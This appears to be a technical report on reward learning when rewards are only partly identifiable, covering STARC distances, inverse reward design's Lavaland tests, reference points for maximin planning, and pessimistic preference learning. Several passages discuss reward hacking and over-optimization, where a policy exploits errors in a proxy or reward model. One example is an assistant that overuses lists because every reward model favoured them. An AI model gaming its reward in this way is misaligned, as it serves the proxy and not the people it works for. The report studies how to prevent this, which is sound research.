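Skalse and Abate used a STARC distance to measure how badly a slightly wrong discount can distort an inferred reward. Under standard models of behaviour, the error can be about 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Skalse wrote in a 2025 summary that the requirement that canonicalization be linear could probably be dropped with some effort. The original paper lists extending the theorems to continuous environments and to several interacting agents as open problems.

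STARC has not replaced EPIC in applied work such as *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. One reason may be that EPIC takes less computation, because it needs no value function. *A Bird's-Eye View* used only 128 samples for canonicalization. Both methods need a true reward for comparison, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends such distances mainly for datasets that include a true reward.

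A STARC distance is specific to one environment. If the courier can choose only between the road and the footpath, the original and redistributed rewards are at distance 0 in dry weather. After the rain, they rank the two routes in opposite orders, so their distance is 1. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful limitation, because an evaluator can use the transitions of the environment where the agent will operate. The evaluator must then know that environment in advance and be able to sample from it.

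*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) instead chooses the measure of error to suit the purpose of the learned reward. For scoring individual trajectories, for example, the measure is the largest error in the total reward of any trajectory. STARC would be unsuitable for that purpose. The courier's original and redistributed rewards are at STARC distance 0 in dry weather, yet they give totals of 10 and 6 for the same successful trip along the footpath.

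### A worst case over policies, not over candidates

The STARC theorems take two rewards and consider the worst switch between policies, whereas maximin takes a policy and finds the candidate reward that gives it the lowest value. Maximin therefore requires comparing a policy's value under different rewards, and a STARC distance doesn't include that comparison.

In the earlier example with policies A, B and C, the four versions of R2 (the original, the original plus 3, the original plus 8 and the original doubled) rank all policies and mixes the same way, so they are at STARC distance 0 from one another. Yet each version led to a different maximin choice when paired with R1. Agreement up to a constant factor isn't enough to determine the maximin choice either, because doubling one candidate can change it.

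Soundness helps a planner whose candidates all lie close together. A policy that is best under one candidate is then nearly best under the others, measured as a share of each candidate's range, so the planner can safely optimize any of them. A planner needs a worst-case rule mainly when its candidates are far apart. A large distance means that optimizing the wrong candidate could lead to high regret, but it gives the planner no way to weigh a loss under one candidate against a gain under another.

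## Inverse reward design: a cautious planner that needed a reference point

One way to make values comparable across candidate rewards is to give one behaviour the same value under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found they needed such a reference point when they built a cautious planner for inverse reward design, a method for robots whose designers may have left something out of the reward.

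### A written reward as evidence

In an example from "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. Her reward works when she tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later comes across lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into the lava.

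Inverse reward design treats the reward that Alice wrote, called the proxy, as evidence about the reward she intended. Rewards are weighted sums of features. A trajectory ξ earns w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists feature counts, such as the number of grass squares crossed, and w lists the weights. The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If w is the intended reward, the probability of a proxy is proportional to exp(β w · φ̃). Here φ̃ stands for the average feature counts of a robot that follows the proxy in training, and β measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w, called the posterior:

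P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w).

P(w) is the prior probability of w, before seeing the proxy, and Z̃(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ̃) over all proxies the designer could have written.

For example, suppose the training map has one dirt route and one grass route, and half of all possible proxies lead the robot along each. With β = 1, a designer for whom dirt is better by 2 writes a proxy that favours dirt with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. A designer for whom grass is better by 2 does so 12% of the time. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, a proxy that favours dirt makes it 88% likely that the designer prefers dirt. Neither route crosses lava, so the weight on lava does not affect these probabilities. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot remains as uncertain about lava as before.

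Computing Z̃(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other sums over trajectories instead of proxies, which amounts to running inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had given β demonstrations with average feature counts φ̃.

### The Lavaland test

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. One robot maximized the proxy reward, while the others sampled reward weights from the posterior and planned for the worst sample. The researchers measured how often each robot entered lava in four versions of the task.

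| Version | What the robot observes | Why the proxy fails on lava |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The terrain type, including lava | The designer never considered lava's weight |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agreed in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers whose distribution depends on the terrain | The designer fitted the reward to dirt, grass and target only |
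| Classifier features | The same 50 numbers, but the proxy is based on a classifier's labels for dirt, grass and target | The classifier may label lava as the target |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the entry rates only as a bar chart, with a scale that runs to 40% for the first two versions and 80% for the last two. The cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal one in both simple versions. They also avoided it with raw observations, although nothing in their input identified lava as a separate terrain. All the robots did much worse with classifier features. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. The cautious robots had a harder inference problem because the proxy was no longer a linear function of the raw observations, so they had to find a linear reward that matched the proxy's behaviour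 and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

These rates don't show whether the robots reached the target. A robot that never moved would have had a perfect score.

### Two ways to take the minimum

Maximizing expected reward over the posterior is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty about lava. The paper's appendix therefore uses maximin over sampled weight vectors w1, w2, and so on, with either of the two minima described earlier. The whole-trajectory version maximizes

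min over i of w_i · φ(ξ).

The per-step version, where s_t is the state at step t, maximizes

Σ_t min over i of w_i · φ(s_t).

With either version, drawing more samples makes the planner more cautious. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the worst sampled value lies around a low percentile of the distribution of values. On average, the lowest of n draws from a continuous distribution falls at the 1/(n + 1) quantile, so the worst of 9 samples falls at roughly the tenth percentile and the worst of 99 at roughly the first.

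The per-step minimum kept robots out of lava much more reliably than the whole-trajectory minimum, and this choice mattered more than the choice of reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspected that the reason was the limited number of samples. In an invented example, a route crosses one square of lava and one of swamp, both absent from training. One sample gives lava −10 and swamp +10, and the other gives the reverse. The route totals 0 under both samples, so its whole-trajectory minimum is 0 and doesn't reflect the danger. The per-step minimum counts −10 for each square, for a total of −20.

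A larger sample would probably include a vector with negative weights for both terrains. But if there are k unfamiliar terrains and each has an even chance of a negative weight, only one vector in 2^k has negative weights for all of them. For each terrain, the per-step minimum needs only one sample with a negative weight, which makes it practical despite the trouble it causes with shaping.

### How the feature encoding decides the action

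Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that adding a fixed vector φ0 to the feature counts of every training trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged. The shift adds w · φ0 to every trajectory's reward, which multiplies exp(β w · φ̃) and every term of Z̃(w) by the same factor, so the factor cancels. However, w · φ0 differs between samples of w, so the same kind of shift at deployment can change which sample is worst.

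This causes the problem in the two-action example mentioned earlier. If actions a1 and a2 have features φ1 and φ2, subtracting φ2 from both makes a2 worth 0 under every sample and a1 worth w_i · (φ1 − φ2) under sample i. The planner therefore chooses a2 unless a1 is better under every sample.

Suppose there are 100 samples, and a1 is better than a2 by 10 under 99 of them and worse by 1 under the last. After the shift, a2 is worth 0 and a1 has a worst case of −1, so the planner chooses a2. If we subtract φ1 instead, a1 is worth 0 and a2 has a worst case of −10, so the planner chooses a1. The choice changes with the encoding of the features, even though the samples are the same.

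In the thesis, Hadfield-Menell explains that each sample is internally consistent but not directly comparable with the others, because many weight vectors give the same relative values but different absolute ones. He adds that perfect inference would remove the problem, since the symmetries in the posterior would cancel out. The two-action example counts against this, because the planner's choice still depends on the encoding under an exact posterior if some of its weight vectors favour a1 and others favour a2.

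### Three reference points

The remedy is to subtract a number c_i from the values under each sample and maximize

min over i of [w_i · φ(ξ) − c_i].

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three choices of c_i:

- The value of the initial state, which amounts to setting that state's features to zero. The robot then tends to stay where it is when the samples disagree strongly about everything else.
- The value of the training feature counts, w_i · φ̃. The robot then falls back on behaviour like what the proxy produced in training.
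- The logarithm of Z(w_i), where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · φ(ξ)) over all trajectories. A maximum-entropy agent with weights w follows ξ with probability exp(w · φ(ξ))/Z(w), so subtracting log Z turns each value into the log probability of the trajectory. The planner picks a trajectory that compares fairly well with the alternatives under every sample.

The three can lead to three different choices. In a made-up example, a delivery robot can wait, take a quiet lane, take a familiar road or take a shortcut. It has two sampled rewards, R1 and R2, and its behaviour in training had the same features as the familiar road.

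| Option | R1 | R2 | Worst case, zero at initial state | Worst case, zero at training behaviour | Worst case, minus log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −11.05 |
| Quiet lane | 3 | 3 | 3 | −5 | −8.05 |
| Familiar road | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −3.05 |
| Shortcut | 11 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2.44 |

The robot takes the quiet lane with the first reference point, the familiar road with the second, and the shortcut with log Z. If a third sampled reward function gave −1 to every route, a robot that sets the initial state's reward to zero would wait. A reference point therefore also works as a default. If a policy is worth 0 under every candidate, another policy can have a higher worst case only if it is worth more than 0 under all of them.

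The initial-state and training references are linear in the reward, as STARC requires of a canonical form. Doubling a sample's weights doubles c_i, and adding two rewards adds their c's. Log Z is not linear, since doubling R2 raises it from 3.44 to 6.15 rather than 6.88.

Subtracting log Z means that expressing all the samples in a different unit can change the planner's choice, a consequence worked out here and not in the paper. When rewards are large, log Z is close to the value of the best trajectory, so subtracting it leaves roughly the negative of the regret. When rewards are small, log Z is close to the average value over all trajectories, plus a constant that is the same for every sample. If R1 and R2 were both 100 times smaller, the log Z planner would take the familiar road instead of the shortcut. With a linear reference point, the same change has no effect.

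None of the three gives each sample its own unit, so doubling R2 alone makes the robot with its zero at the initial state switch from the quiet lane to the familiar road. The training reference can also fail to cancel shaping, because training and deployment may start in different states. In a discounted task that never ends, shaping lowers the value of each deployment trajectory by the potential of the deployment starting state, and the value of the training behaviour by the potential of the training starting state. Subtracting the training value leaves the difference between these two potentials.

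### Which reference point did best

In a preliminary comparison on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions of Lavaland, the training feature counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attributed this to the similarity between training and test maps. Even with lava on the map, the robot could usually find a route like those it had taken in training. They expected the best reference point to depend on the situation and left the question to future work.

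If the robot can't do anything like the training behaviour in deployment, even its best worst case relative to the training reference may be far below zero. Waiting is usually possible, but it isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is a car in a motorway lane.

The comparison is also limited as evidence. The researchers used it to choose the planner for their main experiment, so they had already tuned that planner on two of the four versions. And too much waiting can't explain why the initial-state reference did worse, since a robot that never moved would have avoided all lava.

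### Avoiding the pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and would steer clear of a giant pot of gold. The training maps contain no evidence about lava or gold, so some samples give each a very low weight. None of the three reference points lets the robot tell lava from gold. The researchers thought the solution would be to ask the designer further questions.

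In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) built a planner that does this. The robot collects a batch of environments it encounters while in use. For each one, a person chooses which of several reward functions produces the best behaviour. The answers update the posterior over reward weights, including those of features that were absent at first.

Until it has learned enough, the robot uses either the per-step minimum or the average reward minus a multiple of the variance across samples. Liampas mentions the reference points of inverse reward design but doesn't use one. The variance penalty has the same weakness as the minimum. The reward for an action whose features are all zero doesn't vary with the weights, so a large enough penalty favours whichever action the encoding puts at zero.

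Hadfield-Menell's thesis also describes a way to gather more information. The designer writes a separate proxy for each of several training environments, and the robot combines them into one posterior and plans with its mean. In a study with 30 participants and five terrain types, writing separate proxies took less time than writing a single reward for all the environments and led to lower regret in new ones. Planning with the mean needs no reference point, but the robot is no longer especially cautious about terrain absent from all the training environments.

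Another approach, used by Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, is to fix the uncertain weights before deployment. They compute a posterior for each terrain's weight over a fixed list of possible values. If the posterior is close to uniform, the terrain gets the lowest value on the list; otherwise it gets its expected value. The robot then plans with a single reward, so it never has to compare values across candidates. In a simulated village, it completely avoided the dangerous terrain in two of three tests. The designer still has to choose the lowest value on the list, and the rule would give that value to gold too.

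### Softening the minimum and keeping the reference point

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) considered a planner overly conservative if it completely avoids a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava. They replaced the minimum with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 10%. Their planner maximizes λ times the expected value plus (1 − λ) times the CVaR, with λ between 0 and 1. A linear program finds the best policy.

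Brown and colleagues apply this rule either to the policy's value or to its value minus the demonstrator's value under the same reward, which they call baseline regret. The demonstrator's value is essentially the training-feature reference, with a human demonstrator in place of a robot that follows a proxy. The reference doesn't affect the expected-value part of the objective, but it can change which rewards fall in the worst 10%.

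In the delivery example, suppose that R1 and R2 are equally likely and that the demonstrator took the familiar road. Relative to that road, the shortcut is worth 3 more under R1 and 1 less under R2. This relative value has an average of 1 and a CVaR of −1, so the planner takes the shortcut when λ is above one half and copies the demonstrator when λ is lower.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the method to continuous control and included a test much like Lavaland. A simulated robot arm learned from preferences between demonstrations, none of which entered one region. The posterior weights for that region ranged from −1 to +1, with a positive average. Over episodes of 200 steps, the risk-averse arm spent an average of 1.7 steps there, compared with 13.5 for an arm that used the average reward and 28.4 for one that used the most likely reward.

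The cautious arm still reached its goal. It spent 102 steps at the target, compared with 94.5 for the arm with the average reward, but results varied too much between episodes for the difference to be meaningful. In a navigation task, a fully cautious planner (λ = 0) had a lower expected return and a worse CVaR than one with λ = 0.2, probably because training became unstable when it focused entirely on the worst outcomes.

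## Pessimistic learning from preferences: subtracting a reference policy

Inverse reward design needed a reference point because a designer's proxy reward doesn't determine the zero point of the intended reward. The same is true of people's comparisons, from which developers of language models commonly learn rewards. Researchers studying cautious planning with such rewards built a reference into their algorithm and proved guarantees for it.

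### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley-Terry model relates rewards to preferences. If a person compares answers y1 and y2 to a prompt x, the probability of preferring y2 is

P(y2 preferred to y1) = σ(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

An answer wins 73% of the time if its reward is 1 higher than the other answer's, and 95% of the time if it is 3 higher. Developers train a reward model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the reward function r that makes the recorded choices most probable.

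These probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so any term that depends only on the prompt cancels. For any function C, the reward r(x, y) + C(x) therefore fits the data exactly as well as r does.

Adding C(x) to the reward is a case of potential shaping in which the prompt is the starting state and the answer is an action that ends the episode. The potential is −C(x) at the prompt and zero at the end. The same freedom exists when people compare longer trajectories that start in the same state.

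The noise in people's choices still fixes the unit of reward, since doubling every reward would turn a 73% preference into an 88% preference. Some data also fix the zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a summary is factual, have no free additive constant.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ · φ(s, a). For a language model, φ is usually the output of the network with its last layer removed. Their algorithm, pessimistic MLE, first finds the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂, then forms a confidence set of all weights θ with

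√[(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂)] ≤ f.

Σ is the average, over all comparisons, of the difference between the two answers' feature vectors times its own transpose. It is large in directions that people's comparisons tested often, so the set is narrow there and wide elsewhere. The small number λ keeps the set bounded. The radius f is large enough for the set to contain the true weights with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

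The algorithm then picks the policy with the best worst case over this set, measured from a reference vector v. If φ(π) is the policy's average feature vector, the worst case is

min θ · (φ(π) − v) = θ̂ · (φ(π) − v) − f · E(π),

where E(π) = √[(φ(π) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ(π) − v)] is an error term. It is large when φ(π) differs from v in a direction that few comparisons tested.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the need for v with one prompt and two answers, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The features differ by (0, 1), so comparisons reveal only the second weight. The first weight adds the same amount to both rewards, like the free constant C(x). With v = (0, 0), the error term for the first answer is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which grows without limit as λ approaches zero. With v = (1, 0), the first feature cancels and the error term is 1/√(1 + λ), which is at most 1.

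They add that subtracting v doesn't change the resulting policy. That is true when the planner uses a single θ, but a calculation made for this report shows that it can be false when the planner uses the worst case. Suppose the estimated first weight is w, the estimated second weight is 0.5, the radius f is 1 and λ is 0.01.

| Reference v | Worst case, first answer | Worst case, second answer | Choice |
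|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | w − 9.55 | w − 10.00 | First |
| (1, 0), the second answer | −0.50 | 0 | Second |
| (1, 1), the first answer | 0 | −1.50 | First |

With v = (0, 0), both answers receive almost the same huge penalty, so the planner picks the one with the higher estimated reward and barely accounts for uncertainty in the one weight that matters. When v is one of the answers, the planner chooses that answer unless the other's estimated reward is higher by more than the margin of error.

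Zhu and colleagues also require the weights in θ to sum to zero, so that the data can identify them. If every answer has its own feature, this sets the average reward across answers to zero, which is a reasonable zero point. With other features, the effect depends on the encoding. In the example, the constraint forces the weights into the form (−u, u), so the first answer has reward 0 under every candidate and becomes the reference by accident. The error term can grow without limit because the formula containing it omits this constraint.

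The guarantee compares the chosen policy with any other policy π, and it holds if the confidence set contains the true weights. In that case, the chosen policy's true value is at least its worst-case value, which is at least as high as π's because the algorithm maximized it. The worst-case value of π is at most 2f · E(π) below its true value. All these values are relative to v, whose contribution cancels when the two policies are compared, so the chosen policy's true value is at most 2f · E(π) below π's.

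Choosing the policy that is best under θ̂ alone has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four answers in which this method's expected loss stays at 0.1 or more however many comparisons it uses. Pessimistic MLE discounts answers that rarely appear in the data, so its loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

The theorem holds for any v. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data, as a rule of thumb. With many prompts, this choice can bring back the problem in the example, because a vector taken from one prompt doesn't cancel features specific to the others. Averaging the features of a reference policy over the same prompts does cancel them.

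*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the average features of a reference policy, typically the model before preference training, so that this policy's average reward is zero. The objective also penalizes the new policy for moving away from that model. If the algorithm applies the error term to a policy's average features, the result is at least as good as the reference policy, however poor the data are. Another version penalizes each answer separately, which is easier to combine with standard training software. However, the guarantee no longer follows, because the reference policy's own answers vary around their average and so are penalized too.

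### FREEHAND: a reference distribution over trajectories

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to neural networks and other reward functions that aren't weighted sums of known features. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, allows rewards for whole trajectories. It finds the maximum-likelihood reward function, then keeps every reward function in the chosen class whose log-likelihood is within a set amount of the maximum. From this set ℛ it computes

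π̂ = the policy that maximizes min over r in ℛ of [J(π; r) − E_ref r(τ)],

where E_ref r(τ) is the average reward of trajectories τ drawn from a reference distribution.

The subtraction is necessary because likelihood depends only on reward differences. If r fits the data well, its estimate of r(τ1) − r(τ0) must be accurate for most pairs similar to those people compared. But r + 50 has exactly the same likelihood, so the data do not constrain the reward of a single trajectory. Zhan and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, and without a reference, this assumption would determine the zero point. If the class contains all shifted versions of r within these limits, the version that gives its worst trajectory a reward of 0 always attains the minimum.

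With high probability, FREEHAND's loss compared with a target policy is at most a constant times

C · κ · √(complexity of the reward class / number of comparisons).

The coverage coefficient C measures how much worse a candidate reward can be at comparing the target with the reference than at comparing pairs in the data. The factor κ is one over the smallest slope of σ across the possible reward differences. It grows from about 150 when rewards range from 0 to 5 to about 22,000 when they range from 0 to 10, because the size of a reward difference is hard to infer from a nearly unanimous preference.

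If the target is the reference itself, C is zero because there is nothing to compare. FREEHAND's policy is therefore at least as good as the reference, with no loss from limited data. So Zhan and colleagues recommend using as the reference the distribution that produced one of the two trajectories in each comparison, which guarantees a policy at least as good as the behaviour in the data.

For other targets, C can be very large. If the target policy is twice as likely as the policy that generated the data to take each of the 20 actions in a trajectory, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole trajectory. Zhan and colleagues proved that good coverage of individual steps isn't enough to learn from trajectory comparisons, even if the true reward is a sum over steps.

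The guarantees hold for every reference, so they don't determine which one to use, but the choice still matters. Suppose the set contains R1, which assigns 10, 6 and 0 to the earlier policies A, B and C, and R2, which assigns them 2, 5 and 4.

| Reference | Worst case of A | Worst case of B | Worst case of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −4 | −10 | A |
| B | −3 | 0 | −6 | B |
| C | −2 | 1 | 0 | B |
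| A or B, each half the time | −1.5 | −2 | −8 | The same mix |

FREEHAND improves on C because B is better under both rewards. It returns the other references unchanged because they are efficient. A policy that is at least as good as the data may therefore be no better than the data, and which efficient policy the planner chooses depends on who generated the data.

Some pessimistic methods subtract nothing, which is the same as setting v to zero. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) try to discourage people from misreporting their preferences. They build a confidence set for each person, combine the sets by taking medians, and score each policy by the minimum of θ · φ(π) over the combined set. They assume that the policies' average feature vectors fill a box. If the box contains the origin, as in their simplest case, some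 policy has average features of zero and serves as the reference.

### The minimum over several reward models

Computing a confidence set for a large neural network is difficult, so many developers train several reward models instead. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives each answer the lowest reward from any model in the ensemble. Its rationale is that the language model can't exploit an error as long as at least one reward model doesn't overestimate the true reward. But comparisons determine the true reward only up to a constant for each prompt. A reward model with a low enough constant never overestimates anything, and the minimum is then always that model's reward, whether or not it ranks the answers correctly.

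In a made-up example, two reward models score a short, a medium and a long answer to each of two prompts. Model 1 favours short answers and Model 2 favours long ones, by the same amounts for both prompts.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, both prompts | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Model 2, first prompt | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| Model 2, second prompt | −14 | −9 | −7 |
| Minimum, first prompt | 3 | 1 | −4 |
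| Minimum, second prompt | −14 | −9 | −7 |
| Minimum after centring, both prompts | −4 | 1 | −4 |

Model 2 has an offset of +10 for the first prompt and −10 for the second. These offsets don't affect the preferences it predicts, but they make Model 1's score the lower one for every answer to the first prompt and Model 2's the lower one for every answer to the second. The planner therefore gives a short answer to the first prompt and a long answer to the second. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt removes the offsets. The planner then gives the medium answer to both prompts, because it is the only one that both models score above average.

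Averaging the two models would select the medium answer even without centring. Averaging each model's reward over both prompts before taking the minimum would also select it, because Model 2's offsets happen to cancel. Taking the minimum separately for each prompt causes the problem here, for the same reason that taking it at every step did with shaping.

Eisenstein and colleagues remove the offsets during training by penalizing the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison. This pushes the average reward of the preferred and rejected answers toward zero. In effect, the answers in the data become the reference for each prompt, much as in FREEHAND.

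Even with this correction, they found that the minimum generally did slightly worse than the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation. How the models differed from one another mattered more than how their scores were combined. In one summarization test, the language model generated several summaries and a reward model or ensemble picked one. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with an ordinary one from the same language model.

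| What picked the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models that shared their pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models pretrained separately | 90% |

No choice of zero point for the rewards helps when all the models make the same mistake. After Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on an ensemble's mean reward, about half of its answers were in list format, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Every model in the ensemble rewarded lists, so disagreement among the models did not reveal the problem.

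### Centring and scaling since 2024

The most direct descendant of these ideas is PEPO, introduced by Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A model π trained this way from a starting model π0 implies the reward

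r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where β sets how closely π must stay to π0. The last term depends only on the prompt and is too expensive to compute. Dropping it leaves a reward with β log Z(x) subtracted, which resembles the third reference point of inverse reward design.

PEPO trains several models on separate parts of the data. From each model's log ratio for an answer, it subtracts the model's average log ratio for answers to the same prompt in the other parts of the data, so that the average answer scores zero. It then takes the minimum across models. Barla and colleagues proved that, for finite numbers of prompts and answers, PEPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well. The proof requires enough models to make the minimum reliably pessimistic, but each additional model leaves less data for the others.

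Tests on the AlpacaEval2 benchmark measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of its starting model. They used a faster version of the method that combines the models token by token.

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The other two methods are also designed to be pessimistic. The comparison supports PEPO as a whole, but it doesn't separate the effect of centring from the effect of using several models.

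A simpler remedy is to subtract a running mean of the rewards, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among standard fixes for reward models. This removes a constant shared by all prompts but not one that differs from prompt to prompt. In the example above, Model 2's six scores already average zero, so subtracting their mean would change nothing.

*DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate answers when reward models disagree, standardizes each model's scores for each prompt by subtracting the mean score over all candidates and dividing by the standard deviation. This sets both a zero and a unit, but both depend on which candidates the language model generated. Suppose we add a garbled fourth answer to the first prompt, and Model 1 scores this answer at −100 and Model 2 scores it at 10. After standardizing, the worst case is 0.34 for the medium answer and 0.42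 for the long one. A planner that picks the answer with the highest minimum score switches from medium to long because of an answer it would never choose.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) summarizes the weaknesses of other ways of rescaling. Replacing scores with ranks discards the size of the differences between them. Rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 makes the result sensitive to outliers. Standardizing with a mean and standard deviation computed in advance may fail when new data differ from the data used to compute them.

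Dividing by the standard deviation also discards information that the Bradley-Terry model provides. If a reward model's scores for several answers differ by only 0.01, the model predicts that people will be almost evenly split between them. Standardizing magnifies those differences until they count as much as large differences in another model's scores.

The experimental results mostly concern averages and sums of rewards, where scale matters but a constant for each prompt does not. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, normalized each reward model before averaging the ensemble. Without this step, the average score on nine simulated locomotion datasets fell from 82.9 to 80.3. But performance dropped significantly when they applied their normalization to the true rewards. They think this made the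 agent's value estimates inaccurate.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator on a learned preference score and a checklist of whether the image matched the prompt. Training on either reward alone made the other worse. Normalizing each reward separately for each prompt before combining them improved both, and the gain in matching the prompt exceeded the 6.8% from training on the checklist alone. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead normalizes each reward over a whole training batch, to keep the reward with the largest scale from dominating. This is sufficient when the rewards are summed, but if the method took their minimum, each reward's offset for each prompt would again influence which image scored highest.

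## Inverse reinforcement learning: bounded reward sets and anchor actions

We can infer the unit of people's reward from the noise in their comparisons, but we can't infer either the zero or the unit from the behaviour of a perfect expert. If the courier always takes the footpath, we learn that it is the best route, but not how much better it is than the others.

The feasible set contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. It always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study how a planner should use this set when it has to act in a new environment. Their rewards depend only on the state and action. If the expert visits every state, each reward in the feasible set has the form

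r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s')] + A(s, a).

V can be any function of states, and A is zero for the expert's actions and zero or negative for all others. V is the optimal value function of the reward, and A is the value of an action minus the value of the best action. If the expert is noisy and the noise level is known, only V remains free, which is the shaping ambiguity described earlier.

### Why every policy ties

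A planner can't choose a policy by maximizing its worst-case value over this set, because the value of the starting state can be any negative number. Lazzati and Metelli therefore look for the policy that minimizes the largest regret over the feasible set. This works in the expert's own environment, since copying a perfect expert has zero regret under every feasible reward.

It can fail in a new environment. In their example, the expert takes action a1 in the starting state. In the new environment, a1 keeps the agent in that state forever, and another action leads away for good. Two kinds of reward both fit the expert's behaviour:

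- One pays nothing in the starting state and k everywhere else. An agent that keeps choosing a1 then has a regret of γk/(1 − γ).
- The other pays k for a1 in the starting state and for any action in one other state, and nothing elsewhere. An agent that ever departs from a1 in the starting state then has a regret proportional to k.

Since k can be any positive number, every policy has infinite worst-case regret. Every policy therefore solves the minimization problem equally well.

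The courier's problem shows why this happens. Suppose the footpath beats the road by D in dry weather. Rain moves 20 percentage points of probability from home to the ditch, and γ is 0.9, so in the rain the footpath's lead is

D + 0.18 × (V(ditch) − V(home)).

V can take any value, so the second term can be any positive or negative number. The footpath, the road and every mix of the two can therefore have unlimited regret. This argument, which is not in the paper, also applies to a noisy expert, because knowing D exactly doesn't help if V is unrestricted.

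### What the bound decides

The usual remedy is to limit the size of the rewards. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* requires every reward to lie between 0 and 1. In its demonstration, a planner used six pieces of feedback to estimate how strongly a person preferred one driving policy to another. Over the feasible set, the difference in value between the two policies ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The method's estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39.

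When Lazzati and Metelli discuss this method, they limit each reward to between −1 and 1, which makes the set of allowed rewards a hypercube. They object that it is unclear what bias this choice introduces compared with another bounded set.

For a perfect expert, the size of the hypercube doesn't affect the choice. Multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number gives another feasible reward, so doubling the limits doubles every policy's worst-case regret. The shape of the reward set does affect the choice, as the courier example shows. The table assumes the expert took the footpath in dry weather, and gives the mix with the smallest worst-case regret in the rain.

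| Limits on the candidate rewards | Footpath's lead over the road in the rain | Probability of taking the footpath |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward between −1 and 1 | −0.36 to 3.26 | 90% |
| V and A between −1 and 1 | −0.36 to 1.36 | 79% |
| V between −10 and 10, A between −1 and 1 | −3.6 to 4.6 | 56% |

Each of these sets contains a scaled copy of every feasible reward. The sets differ in how large each reward can be relative to the others, which determines the mix.

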